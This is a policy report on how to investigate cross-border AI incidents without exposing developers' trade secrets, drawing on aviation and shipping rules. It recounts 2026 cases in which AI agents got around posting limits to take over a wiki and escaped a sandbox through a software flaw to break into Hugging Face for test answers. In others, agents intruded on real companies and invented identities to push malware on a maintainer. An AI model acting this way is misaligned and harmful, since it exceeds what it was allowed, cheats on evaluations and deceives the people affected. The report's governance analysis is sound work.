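# Investigating AI incidents across borders while protecting proprietary model details

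## What an AI incident investigation has to find out, and who holds the evidence

An AI incident investigation examines how an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Investigators need to establish what the system did, which technical and human failures allowed it and, if the system acted on its own over many steps, what goal it was pursuing. Aviation and shipping have long had international rules for such investigations, including when the manufacturer is in one country and the wreck in another. AI has no comparable rules. A handful of companies train the most capable models, but their effects reach people all over the world. The company that trained a model, its developer, holds most of the records that would explain the model's behaviour. Developers treat their models as trade secrets, meaning information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable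 steps to protect.

### Four cases from 2026

In May 2026, agents built by OpenAI began to take over DseWiki, a small wiki (a site whose visitors can edit the pages) for German-speaking programmers. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), thousands of these agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it, and they got round the restriction and left about 18,000 messages. Most news reports called the site German, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, traced it to Graz in Austria, where Helmut Leitner runs it as one of a group of wikis. The harm was therefore in Austria, the developer and its records were in the United States, and by September the European Commission in Brussels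 was asking questions about the incident.

The researchers' figure of 18,000 covers six wikis between 11 May and 2 July. Their published data contain 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on the DseWiki. At the peak, a moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day by hand while about 400 new ones appeared. Leitner has since required a password for editing.

The public learned of this from outsiders. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) drew on new research and on two people familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. A day after their report came out, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The researchers recovered much of what the agents wrote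 but learned much less about why they wrote it. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) attributed the posts to what was "likely" an internal test of hacking ability. Cornelißen found the agents swapping answers to questions about wages and education statistics, which sounds like a different sort of test. OpenAI's own record of the task would show which it was.

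On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the break-in happened. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks, and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them later joined the attack. Both companies are headquartered in the United States, which makes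 this the least international of the four cases.

On 30 July Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's staff had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude reached the internet and broke into these systems. The earliest dated from April. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software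 package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic did not name the three organisations or their countries, so a reader cannot tell which governments might have a claim to investigate.

The fourth case began in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 agents took 17 of the actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found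 no resulting harm. AISI was the operator, the body running the system when the incident happened, while the developers were American companies.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that commentators tended to treat these cases as one. He pointed out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment at Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic had connected its tests to the internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. In his view, the cases were alike in that nobody was monitoring the agents. An investigator would also have to find out why the agents misbehaved. AISI reported that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty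 prompt can't explain all of the misconduct.

Arnold and Llerena listed what the public still did not know about Hugging Face in July: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how far the models differed from those on public sale, when the company noticed, and whether it had seen earlier warnings. The same questions would apply to most such cases, and nearly all the answers are in the developer's files.

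### The evidence, and why developers guard it

The most useful single record is the transcript, which contains an agent's inputs, reasoning text, actions and tool outputs. Whoever operates the agent normally has it, and a developer running the model on its own servers may also keep a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic were both operators and developers in their own cases. AISI searched its own transcripts with automated scans and by hand. Transcripts are not only commercially sensitive, since they can also contain stolen passwords, customers' data or working instructions for an attack. Anthropic promised to publish one of its six transcripts, lightly redacted, and withheld the rest to protect the organisations affected.

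The transcript includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. It is the closest thing to testimony in these cases. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, and then reasoned that it was still in a simulation. This text may not reflect what drove the action, so an investigator cannot assume it is accurate. Developers often show customers only a summary of it, partly because a competitor could use the full text to train a rival model.

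Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. An investigator who wants to rerun the same model under different conditions needs someone to load its weights onto a computer. Some developers publish their weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their leading models private, because anyone who steals them has in effect copied the model without paying to develop it. An outside operator usually sends requests to the developer's servers and gets text back, so it can hold a complete transcript without having the weights.

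Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from doing harm: training that teaches it to refuse, filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of its use. The developer knows how they work but keeps the details private, because a description of a filter would help people evade it. The operator should know which safeguards were switched on. At Hugging Face, in Anthropic's tests and at AISI, the operators had deliberately run models without some of the usual filters to measure what the models could do.

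Training records cover the data a model learned from, the behaviour its training rewarded, and its successive versions. They could show whether a developer had unwittingly rewarded the behaviour that later caused the harm. They also show how the product was made, which would help a rival even without the weights, and they may expose the company to lawsuits over the data. Operators and victims hardly ever see them.

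Some of the evidence has little to do with the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) argues that investigators also need organisational context, such as design decisions that changed after deployment, the safeguards the company had documented, and how staff approved decisions or escalated concerns. The proof of Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular, for example, would be in the two companies' messages and configuration files.

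The victim's side has more evidence of what happened than this may suggest. The wiki had its edit history, and GitHub, which hosted the software project in the AISI case, had records of the accounts the agent created. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. But this kind of evidence starts when the agent first acts on outside systems, so it leaves out the task, instructions and reasoning that came before.

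### What counts as an AI incident

Whether anyone has to report an event, or may investigate it, often depends on how an incident is defined. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or "property, communities or the environment".

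The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident". It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

California's law on advanced models, SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: injury or death following the theft of or tampering with model weights, injury or death following loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed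 to elicit it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Leaving aside whether each law reaches each case at all, the definitions sort the four cases roughly as follows.

| Case | OECD: AI incident | EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | Yes | Doubtful; the damage was modest | Doubtful; little sign of catastrophic risk |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Unclear; depends on the damage | Unclear; catastrophic risk is hard to show |
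| Anthropic | Yes | Unclear; depends on whose data Claude reached | Probably not; no reported deception of Anthropic |
| AISI | No; no harm found | No; no harm found | Probably not; the agent deceived outsiders |

The OECD column is the easiest to fill in. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor, already treats the wiki and Hugging Face cases as incidents, though the monitor does not represent the OECD's official views. The EU column depends on facts that outsiders lack. If the rows of data that Claude reached described people in Europe, the breach might count as an infringement of their fundamental rights, but only Anthropic and the affected company can say whether the data did. OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the wiki, but according to Rabiega's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked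 German website, Commission says*, the Commission's spokesperson would not say when, so outsiders cannot check whether it was prompt.

Arnold and Llerena applied the Californian test to the Hugging Face case and were unsure whether it was met. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may just have used every means available to finish the task, and the link to catastrophe is weak because there were no injuries and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that only a report would reveal. The AISI case involves the clearest deception of the four, but it probably falls outside all three definitions because the attempt failed and the people deceived were not the developer. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also counts "near harm". That is the better rule for preventing future incidents, since the AISI attempt failed mainly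 because a maintainer used good judgement.

### Five kinds of inquiry

Several inquiries can follow one incident, and they use the same evidence for different purposes. Incident response comes first and aims to stop the damage. When AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on 28 July, staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Such a response can destroy evidence unless someone copies it first. The wiki's moderator was right to delete the agents' pages, but the researchers then had to reconstruct them.

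A safety investigation aims only to prevent recurrence and is kept separate from any finding of blame or liability. The standard example is aviation, where Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention sets the international rules for investigating accidents and incidents. Anthropic took a somewhat similar approach when it described its review as a "blameless postmortem", but the company was examining itself. The research groups METR and Redwood Research came closer to an outside investigation when they examined the Hugging Face incident. They did so at OpenAI's request and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), covered only the events of 7 to 13 July.

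A regulator asks whether a company broke the rules that apply to it, and can usually impose penalties if it did. In the wiki case, the Commission had said by early September that it was "looking into" the matter, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). The Brussels Times wrote of an investigation, which may overstate how far the case had got.

A criminal inquiry is meant to establish whether a person or company committed an offence, such as unauthorised access to a computer. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, so the intent that matters is human. Police may be able to seize evidence that a safety investigator can only request. In a civil suit, someone who has suffered a loss seeks compensation and has to show that the defendant is legally responsible for it. Leitner and the companies that Claude broke into could in principle bring one. Courts can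 order a defendant to hand over documents, sometimes under strict confidentiality.

These purposes conflict. An engineer's frank account of a misconfigured test would help a safety investigator, but it would also help a claimant's lawyer. A developer that fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to say less to everyone, in addition to its reasons for protecting the model. AISI had full transcripts of its own runs and still could not say in its first report when the agent understood that it was acting on real people. A foreign investigator would usually start with far less evidence. Can such an investigator establish what caused an incident, and what the system intended, without the developer revealing its secrets?

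## Which country may investigate, and who may take part

A foreign investigator needs standing, meaning a recognised right to open an inquiry or join another country's, before asking a developer for anything. National laws give police and regulators their powers, but no international agreement settles which country should run a safety investigation of an AI incident. For aviation accidents, international rules give one country the lead and reserve places for several others, while the rules for shipping accidents leave the countries concerned to agree on a leader.

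### Aviation

The current rules are in the thirteenth edition of *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The annex contains Standards, which use "shall", and weaker Recommendations, which use "should".

The State of Occurrence, the country where the accident or incident happens, leads the investigation. It must investigate every accident. It must also investigate every serious incident involving an aircraft of more than 2,250 kg. A serious incident is one with a high probability of an accident, and ICAO notes that the two differ "only in the result". The State of Occurrence must protect the wreckage from damage, theft and tampering, and it appoints an investigator-in-charge, who controls the wreckage, the flight recorders and any other relevant material.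 It may hand over all or part of the investigation to another country or a regional investigation body that agrees to take it on.

Other countries have a right to take part. The State of Registry is the country where the aircraft is registered. The State of the Operator is the country where the airline has its principal place of business, a role that matters mainly for leased and chartered aircraft. The State of Design has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the aircraft's design, and the State of Manufacture has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for final assembly. If a jet designed and built in Brazil, registered in Ireland and leased to a Spanish airline crashes in Morocco, Morocco leads the investigation, and Brazil, Ireland and Spain may each send people.

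Each of these countries may appoint an accredited representative, a person who takes part on its behalf in an investigation run by another country. Accredited representatives normally come from their own country's accident investigation authority, and they may bring advisers. Companies take part through these advisers. The State of Registry or the State of the Operator must appoint at least one adviser proposed by the airline. The States of Design and Manufacture may appoint advisers proposed by the designer and the assembler. If neither of these two States sends a representative, ICAO recommends that the investigating country invite the designer and the assembler directly. After an accident to an aircraft over 2,250 kg, any of the four States that the investigating country specifically asks to participate must appoint a representative.

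Accredited representatives may take part in every aspect of the investigation, under the control of the investigator-in-charge. They may visit the scene, examine the wreckage, obtain witnesses' accounts and suggest questions for them, see all relevant evidence as soon as possible, and receive copies of relevant documents. They may also be present when specialists read out the recorders, and take part in off-site work such as component tests and simulations. They may attend progress meetings, including the deliberations on causes and safety recommendations, and make submissions on any part of the case.

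In return, representatives and their advisers must give the investigating country all the relevant information they have. They may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without that country's express consent, although representatives may report to their own governments so that those governments can act on a safety problem. An AI investigator would most want to copy the duty to share information, because it covers the manufacturer's own engineers. But it covers them only once they have joined as advisers, and although a manufacturer is entitled to take part in this way, nobody is obliged to use that entitlement.

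A country whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries may only appoint an expert, who can visit the scene, see the facts that the investigating country has approved for public release, follow the investigation's progress and receive the final report. The expert has no right to take part in the deliberations or see the underlying evidence. Any country that supplies information, facilities or experts on request may appoint a full accredited representative, though the lead country may limit that person to the matters on which their country helped. Countries that can help the investigation therefore get a larger role than those whose citizens were harmed, which makes sense for an inquiry meant only to prevent recurrence but is hard on the bereaved.

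ICAO also covers cases where the State of Occurrence neither investigates nor delegates the investigation. The State of Registry may then ask in writing to take over, followed in order by the States of the Operator, Design and Manufacture. If the State of Occurrence agrees, or doesn't reply within 30 days, the country that asked should go ahead "with such information as is available". This is only a Recommendation, and a prompt refusal would presumably block it. According to an attached note, the country taking over does not necessarily gain access to the site, the wreckage or other evidence in the State of Occurrence's territory. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, gives the 30-day rule without the note, so a reader could easily think the rule is stronger than it is.

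### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its Casualty Investigation Code in 2008 as resolution MSC.255(84). The mandatory part, which took effect in 2010, requires the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, to make sure that somebody investigates every "very serious marine casualty". This means the total loss of a ship, a death or severe damage to the environment.

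If the casualty happens in another country's territory or territorial sea, that country is the coastal state and also has a claim to investigate. Under the Code, the flag state and the coastal state are to consult and seek agreement on which of them will investigate, or whether they will do it together. When ships with different flags collide on the high seas, the flag states consult in the same way. They can also agree that another "substantially interested State" will investigate.

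The term covers the flag and coastal states. It also covers a country if the casualty significantly damaged its environment, caused or threatened serious harm to the country or its offshore installations, or killed or seriously injured its nationals. A country also qualifies if it has important information that the investigating state considers useful, or some other interest that the investigating state accepts as significant. The investigating state must let all these countries participate, and they must cooperate, in both cases "to the extent practicable".

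If the consultations fail, every country keeps any right it had to investigate by itself. Even when they succeed, another substantially interested state may run a separate inquiry, though the investigators should try to coordinate their timing to avoid conflicting demands on witnesses and evidence. A flag state that participates fully in another state's investigation has met its own obligation.

The Code treats countries whose nationals were killed or injured better than Annex 13 does, since they qualify on the same terms as a country with useful information. It has no equivalent of the State of Design, so the country where the vessel was built can take part only if it has useful information or persuades the investigating state that it has an interest. Participation rights are also vaguer, because a representative can insist on less under "to the extent practicable" than under Annex 13's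 list of entitlements.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell how far an investigation has progressed. *Casualty Investigations* (2026), from the International Union of Marine Insurance (IUMI), warned that without timely and accurate reports, safety improvements may come too late or never. IUMI supports IMO work on an online facility that would show each investigation's status. A new agenda item on reviewing the Code also came up at the 110th session of the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee.

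### The wiki and the AISI test, role by role

Applied to two of the 2026 cases, the roles come out roughly like this.

| Role | Wiki | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence, or coastal state | Austria, most likely | Unclear; the United Kingdom, the United States or the maintainer's country |
| State of Registry, or flag state | None | None |
| State of the Operator | United States (OpenAI) | United Kingdom (AISI) |
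| State of Design | United States (OpenAI) | United States (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| State of Manufacture | United States, if training counts as final assembly | United States, on the same assumption |
| State with citizens killed or seriously injured | None | None |
| Other states with useful information | Wherever the servers were | Wherever the servers were |

Austria's claim to investigate the wiki case is weaker than it seems. Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Leitner provides the hosting space and software for DseWiki but does not operate it. They could not reach the operator, and their article does not include the operator's country or the server's location. Austria is still the best candidate, because somebody there supplied the service that the agents disrupted. If Austria had the powers of a State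 of Occurrence, it would appoint an investigator-in-charge. The United States would send an accredited representative, and OpenAI's engineers could come as advisers but would have a duty to hand over what they knew.

The European Commission received an incident report from OpenAI and, according to The Brussels Times, was in close contact with the company. The Commission was acting as a regulator under EU law, whereas the closest arrangement in Annex 13 would be a regional body acting for Austria by agreement. Leitner told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him, and declined to say whether he had been in touch with any authorities. OpenAI said it was working with dozens of government agencies around the world, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, but none was obviously in the lead.

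Annex 13 would also have changed who heard about the incident and when. If the State of Occurrence does not know about a serious incident, the State of Registry or the State of the Operator must notify it. The people who spoke to Reuters said OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki takeover weeks before outsiders published their findings. If OpenAI had told the US government, a comparable rule for AI would have required the US government to tell Austria. Such a rule would have mattered even more in the Anthropic case, where at least two of the victims had noticed nothing.

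In the AISI case, the operator and the developers were in different countries. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, 2026). The agents' targets were elsewhere. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the project's maintainer that the proposed code contained malware, and the agent then argued with the student through two different accounts. SC Media names the maintainer's account but not their country.

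It is hard to say where this incident occurred, whereas an aircraft near miss happens in one place. The agent sent its commands from AISI's research systems, its false identities were on GitHub, an American platform, and the people it tried to deceive could have been anywhere. Britain was the practical choice to lead the investigation because it had the transcripts and the staff who had set up the test. AISI notified GitHub and the users the agent had dealt with, and contacted other affected parties, but its public summary mentions no notice to a foreign government. Under aviation rules, the UK would have had to notify the United States, whether as the State of Occurrence or the State of the Operator.

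The shipping rules fit this case more easily. Britain and the United States could both claim a substantial interest, agree that Britain should lead, and let the maintainer's country take part once it was identified. They could do this without first deciding where the incident took place.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is where the evidence is. After a crash, the wreckage and the recorders are usually in the State of Occurrence, which needs the manufacturer's help to interpret them. After an AI incident, the developer or operator abroad has the most useful evidence, and giving Austria the lead would not give it that evidence. ICAO obliges any country, on request, to provide the investigating country with all the relevant information "available to it", but a government that has never collected a developer's files has nothing to provide. The 30-day rule doesn't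 help either, because it is meant to let the manufacturer's country take over an inquiry that the State of Occurrence has neglected. In the wiki case, that would have meant the United States taking over from Austria.

One fault in a model can also do harm in many countries at once. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six sets of investigators, who agreed that the agents had used more than ten other sites. These included link shorteners at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee and the University of Toronto, a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. One researcher counted 18 new sites and the group that had found the original wiki counted 23, though Reuters could not verify each claim. Even going by the shorter list, the sites had ties to the United States, Canada and Poland as well as Austria. Under Annex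 13, each country where the agents disrupted a site would be a State of Occurrence, but none suffered enough damage to justify the cost of an inquiry. They could all delegate the inquiry to one country, as the annex permits, or negotiate as flag and coastal states do. Either way, somebody has to notice that the sites belong to one event, which volunteers did here by matching identical strings of text left on different sites.

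The servers may be in yet another country. Investigators traced some of the activity to internet addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but such an address doesn't by itself show which government could demand the records. In aviation, any country whose facilities or services, such as air traffic control, an aircraft used before an accident must give the investigators any relevant information it has. That rule would also suit a data centre if the host government could obtain the centre's logs.

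A drone can crash in one country while its pilot sits in another, which is about as close as aviation comes to an AI agent acting through a distant server. From 26 November 2026, ICAO's rules also cover remotely piloted aircraft that hold an airworthiness certificate or an operator authorisation under its standards. For these aircraft, the investigator-in-charge may examine material including the remote pilot station and the data link to the aircraft. Unmanned aircraft without a remote pilot remain outside the mandatory rules, though countries may investigate accidents involving them.

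An investigator can tell from an aircraft's marks which country registered it, and that country, the State of Registry, investigates when an accident happens outside any country's territory. AI models have no nationality of this kind. The researchers who found the wiki relied partly on the names that the agents had given themselves. About half of these names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI. But anyone can type a username, and a malicious agent could use one to send investigators to the wrong company.

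A developer's home country could stand in for the State of Registry when the developer also runs the model, as OpenAI did. This works less well for a model with published weights, because anyone can download and run it, and the transcripts then stay with an operator the developer may not know about. An international register would not fully solve the problem, because if registration decided who investigated them, developers might register in countries with which they have little other connection, as shipowners often do.

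Finally, the operator may be a government body. ICAO requires an investigation authority to be independent of the aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. If the UK led an investigation of AISI, one part of the government would be examining another, which can work only if the investigators don't answer to the department that runs AISI. AISI instead planned a review by METR and was still working out the review's scope. METR can assess the evidence, but it does not represent any of the countries affected. Some government operations might be exempt from investigation. The Chicago Convention does not apply to aircraft in military, customs or police service, and a similar exemption for AI would cover many of the systems that foreign governments would most want to ask about.

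### When an incident should trigger an international response

Countries would still have to decide which incidents to investigate this way, even if they agreed on everyone's role. Annex 13 defines an accident by death, serious injury, major damage to the aircraft or its disappearance. None of these happened in the wiki case or the AISI test. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a flowchart of eight criteria that sorts AI incidents into three groups: "escalate" for those that need international coordination, "alert" for those that warrant shared information or support, and "discard" for the rest.

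The first two questions in the flowchart are whether AI was a causal factor and whether the law excludes the incident, as it may for military systems. The next step is to check for three triggers for immediate escalation: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. Any one of these is enough, even if nobody has yet confirmed any harm. This rule is based on the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

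If there is no immediate trigger, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and, if there are any, assesses them together. The next criterion is the kind of harm and whether it was at least "severe", the fourth level on the framework's scale. The following two are whether containment needs international coordination and whether permanent damage in one country affects others. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems or countries. Severe harm that spreads across borders leads to escalation, whereas a near miss normally leads to an alert.

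Gomez and colleagues then applied the flowchart to ten incidents, considering what evidence would have been available at each step. Five ended at "escalate": a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign, large-scale sexualised or otherwise non-consensual deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots, a group of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence, and the poisoning of a model's data by multiple agents. An exposed database on a platform for agents and a case of misalignment in an autonomous agent ended at "alert". The flowchart discarded the other three, which were an alleged ricin plot, a case of military targeting and a failure to pass on a credible warning.

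The assessment method worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had played an identifiable part. Harm that builds up gradually was more difficult to assess. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but an assessor looking at one image at a time would never have escalated the matter. Grouping the images solved that problem, but the severity scale caused another. The deepfakes and the psychological harm both scored only "3" in each separate category of harm, which was below the threshold, yet assessors escalated both after considering the aggregate. Those decisions seem to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement, and another team might have decided differently.

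Some harms have no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These users live all over the world, so a test based on cross-border harm would be met either always or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate or severity changes abnormally, much as banks compare fraud losses with a normal level.

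Ten incidents are enough to expose gaps in the criteria but not to show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm, and the people who judged the results had also designed the flowchart. The loss-of-control case shows why definitions matter. Loss of control by the developer is supposed to trigger immediate escalation, but the misaligned agent led only to an alert, so the assessors evidently did not think its developer had lost control in the required sense. The same question would arise in the wiki case, because OpenAI's agents evaded a ban on posting but the company could presumably have shut them down at any time. The criterion on shared causes gives a clearer reason to take the wiki case seriously, since it would treat the wiki and the other sites as one event. The AISI test looks like a near miss, which would lead to an alert. That would mean sharing information but not necessarily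 a joint investigation.

All these judgements need facts, and Gomez and colleagues found that missing data at the start undermined every later step. For instance, a developer may see its model help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next. In the wiki case, the company knew whose agents they were, but the governments that might have applied the criteria did not know there was anything to assess. An international trigger would therefore need something like aviation's duty to notify, and the duty would have to fall on whoever finds out first, which will often be the developer.

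## How investigators establish cause without assigning blame

The country leading an air accident investigation has to explain why the accident happened without deciding whose fault it was, because ICAO makes prevention the investigation's sole objective. An AI investigation that followed this model would have to keep cause separate from fault even when a company's mistake was obvious.

### Causes and contributing factors

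Annex 13 distinguishes an accident's causes from its contributing factors. Causes are the "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination thereof" that led to the accident. Contributing factors are any of the same things whose absence would have made it less likely or its consequences less severe. Under both definitions, identifying a cause or factor does not imply fault or any administrative, civil or criminal liability.

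A contributing factor doesn't have to be decisive. For example, a missing crash barrier can make an accident fatal even though it didn't cause the driver to leave the road. ICAO added its definition of contributing factors in 2013. Investigators may report causes, contributing factors or both, and have to determine them only "if possible".

To test a factor, investigators ask what would have happened without it. In aviation, they can often try this in a simulator. An AI model may act differently each time it is run from the same starting point, so a single rerun proves little. ICAO's definition suits this problem because it is based on probability. If a model misbehaves in half of its runs with a badly worded prompt and in a tenth with a good one, the wording contributed, even though some runs would have gone wrong anyway.

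### Why investigators leave blame to others

The argument for leaving out blame is that investigators need witnesses to speak freely. Suppose an engineer leaves a test network open to the internet by mistake. Investigators can find the open connection in the configuration files, but only the engineer can tell them that the checklist was confusing, or that everyone thought somebody else was checking. If a prosecutor can use that account, a sensible lawyer will advise the engineer to say nothing. Investigators can then recommend closing the connection, but they won't know to correct the checklist, and the next engineer may make the same mistake.

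An inquiry into blame can also stop too early, because once a court has established who broke a rule, it has little reason to ask why the rule was so easy to break.

Annex 13 therefore requires a safety investigation to be separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings to apportion blame or liability. ICAO suggests using different experts for each, though it accepts that they will probably have to coordinate at the accident site and when gathering facts. It also recommends that countries arrange cooperation between investigators and judicial authorities, so that a court case doesn't hold up the safety work. Separation alone doesn't give the engineer immunity, which depends on how well the law protects witness statements.

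People who have lost relatives, or whose systems an agent has broken into, may find it hard to accept an investigation that doesn't assign blame. They may want an admission, compensation or a conviction. When investigators list a company's decision as a contributing factor but decline to say whether the company was at fault, they can seem to be excusing it.

When an investigation assigns no blame, a separate inquiry can still hold the company to account. Keeping the two separate mainly protects what people say, since flight data and server logs are just as reliable when a court uses them too. But the company is held to account only if somebody opens the other inquiry, as usually happens after a fatal air crash. After an AI incident that did modest damage in several countries, perhaps nobody would, and the developer could then present its own blameless review as the end of the matter.

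### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. It was the second 737 MAX crash in just over four months and led to a 20-month worldwide grounding, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*.

Ethiopia led the investigation as the State of Occurrence. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) represented the country where Boeing designed and built the aircraft. France's investigation authority, the BEA, took part because Ethiopia asked it to analyse the damaged flight recorders. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, Ethiopia sent the recorders to Paris to keep the work independent of the American manufacturer.

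BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* summarizes Ethiopia's findings. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air began to give false readings. Its readings reached 74.5 degrees, while those from the right sensor never went above 15.3. After the crew retracted the flaps, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to the false readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots pulled back on the controls, at times with more than 100 pounds of force.

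All three agencies agreed that MCAS played a part in the crash. Ethiopia's investigators named it as the only probable cause, and every contributing factor they listed also concerned MCAS. Their evidence was strong because the flight data recorded the false readings, the automatic commands and the force the pilots applied.

The BEA accepted this analysis but thought it left out the crew's part, especially before MCAS first activated. It compared the flight data and the cockpit voice recording with the crew's required procedures. When the stall warning sounded, the pilots should have disconnected the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Instead, the captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt. The autothrottle stayed on and left the engines at take-off power, so the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed and became harder to control.

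The BEA also had evidence from Boeing's engineering simulator, where other crews found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed to relieve the pressure on the controls, whereas the captain had used too little. The BEA concluded from the voice recording that the first officer, who had only 300 hours of flying experience, was probably overwhelmed. After the earlier 737 MAX crash, the airline had distributed information about MCAS only through a system called Logipad, which could not show whether pilots had read and understood it. The BEA wanted the report to list this as a contributing factor too.

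The NTSB (2023) also criticised the Ethiopian report's "insufficient attention to the human performance aspects". The NTSB is from Boeing's home country and the Ethiopian state owned the airline, so each side had a possible reason to prefer its own account. It is harder to argue that the BEA had such a reason, since Airbus, Boeing's main rival, is based in France.

ICAO's definitions allow both accounts, because MCAS can have caused the crash while the crew's actions made it more likely. Neither finding means that the pilots were at fault. By leaving out the crew's actions, Ethiopia lost an opportunity to learn about training. But investigators can't stop others from using their findings to assign blame, and a manufacturer facing lawsuits would welcome an official list of pilot errors.

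Annex 13 has a procedure for such disagreements. The investigating country sends a draft to the participating countries, which have 60 days to comment. It must then either amend the report or, if it disagrees, append the comments if the commenting country wants that. The BEA and the NTSB discussed drafts with Ethiopia from January 2021 and eventually asked it to append their comments. Ethiopia published the report on 23 December 2022 without appending the BEA's comments, and linked to a BEA document that was not the final version.

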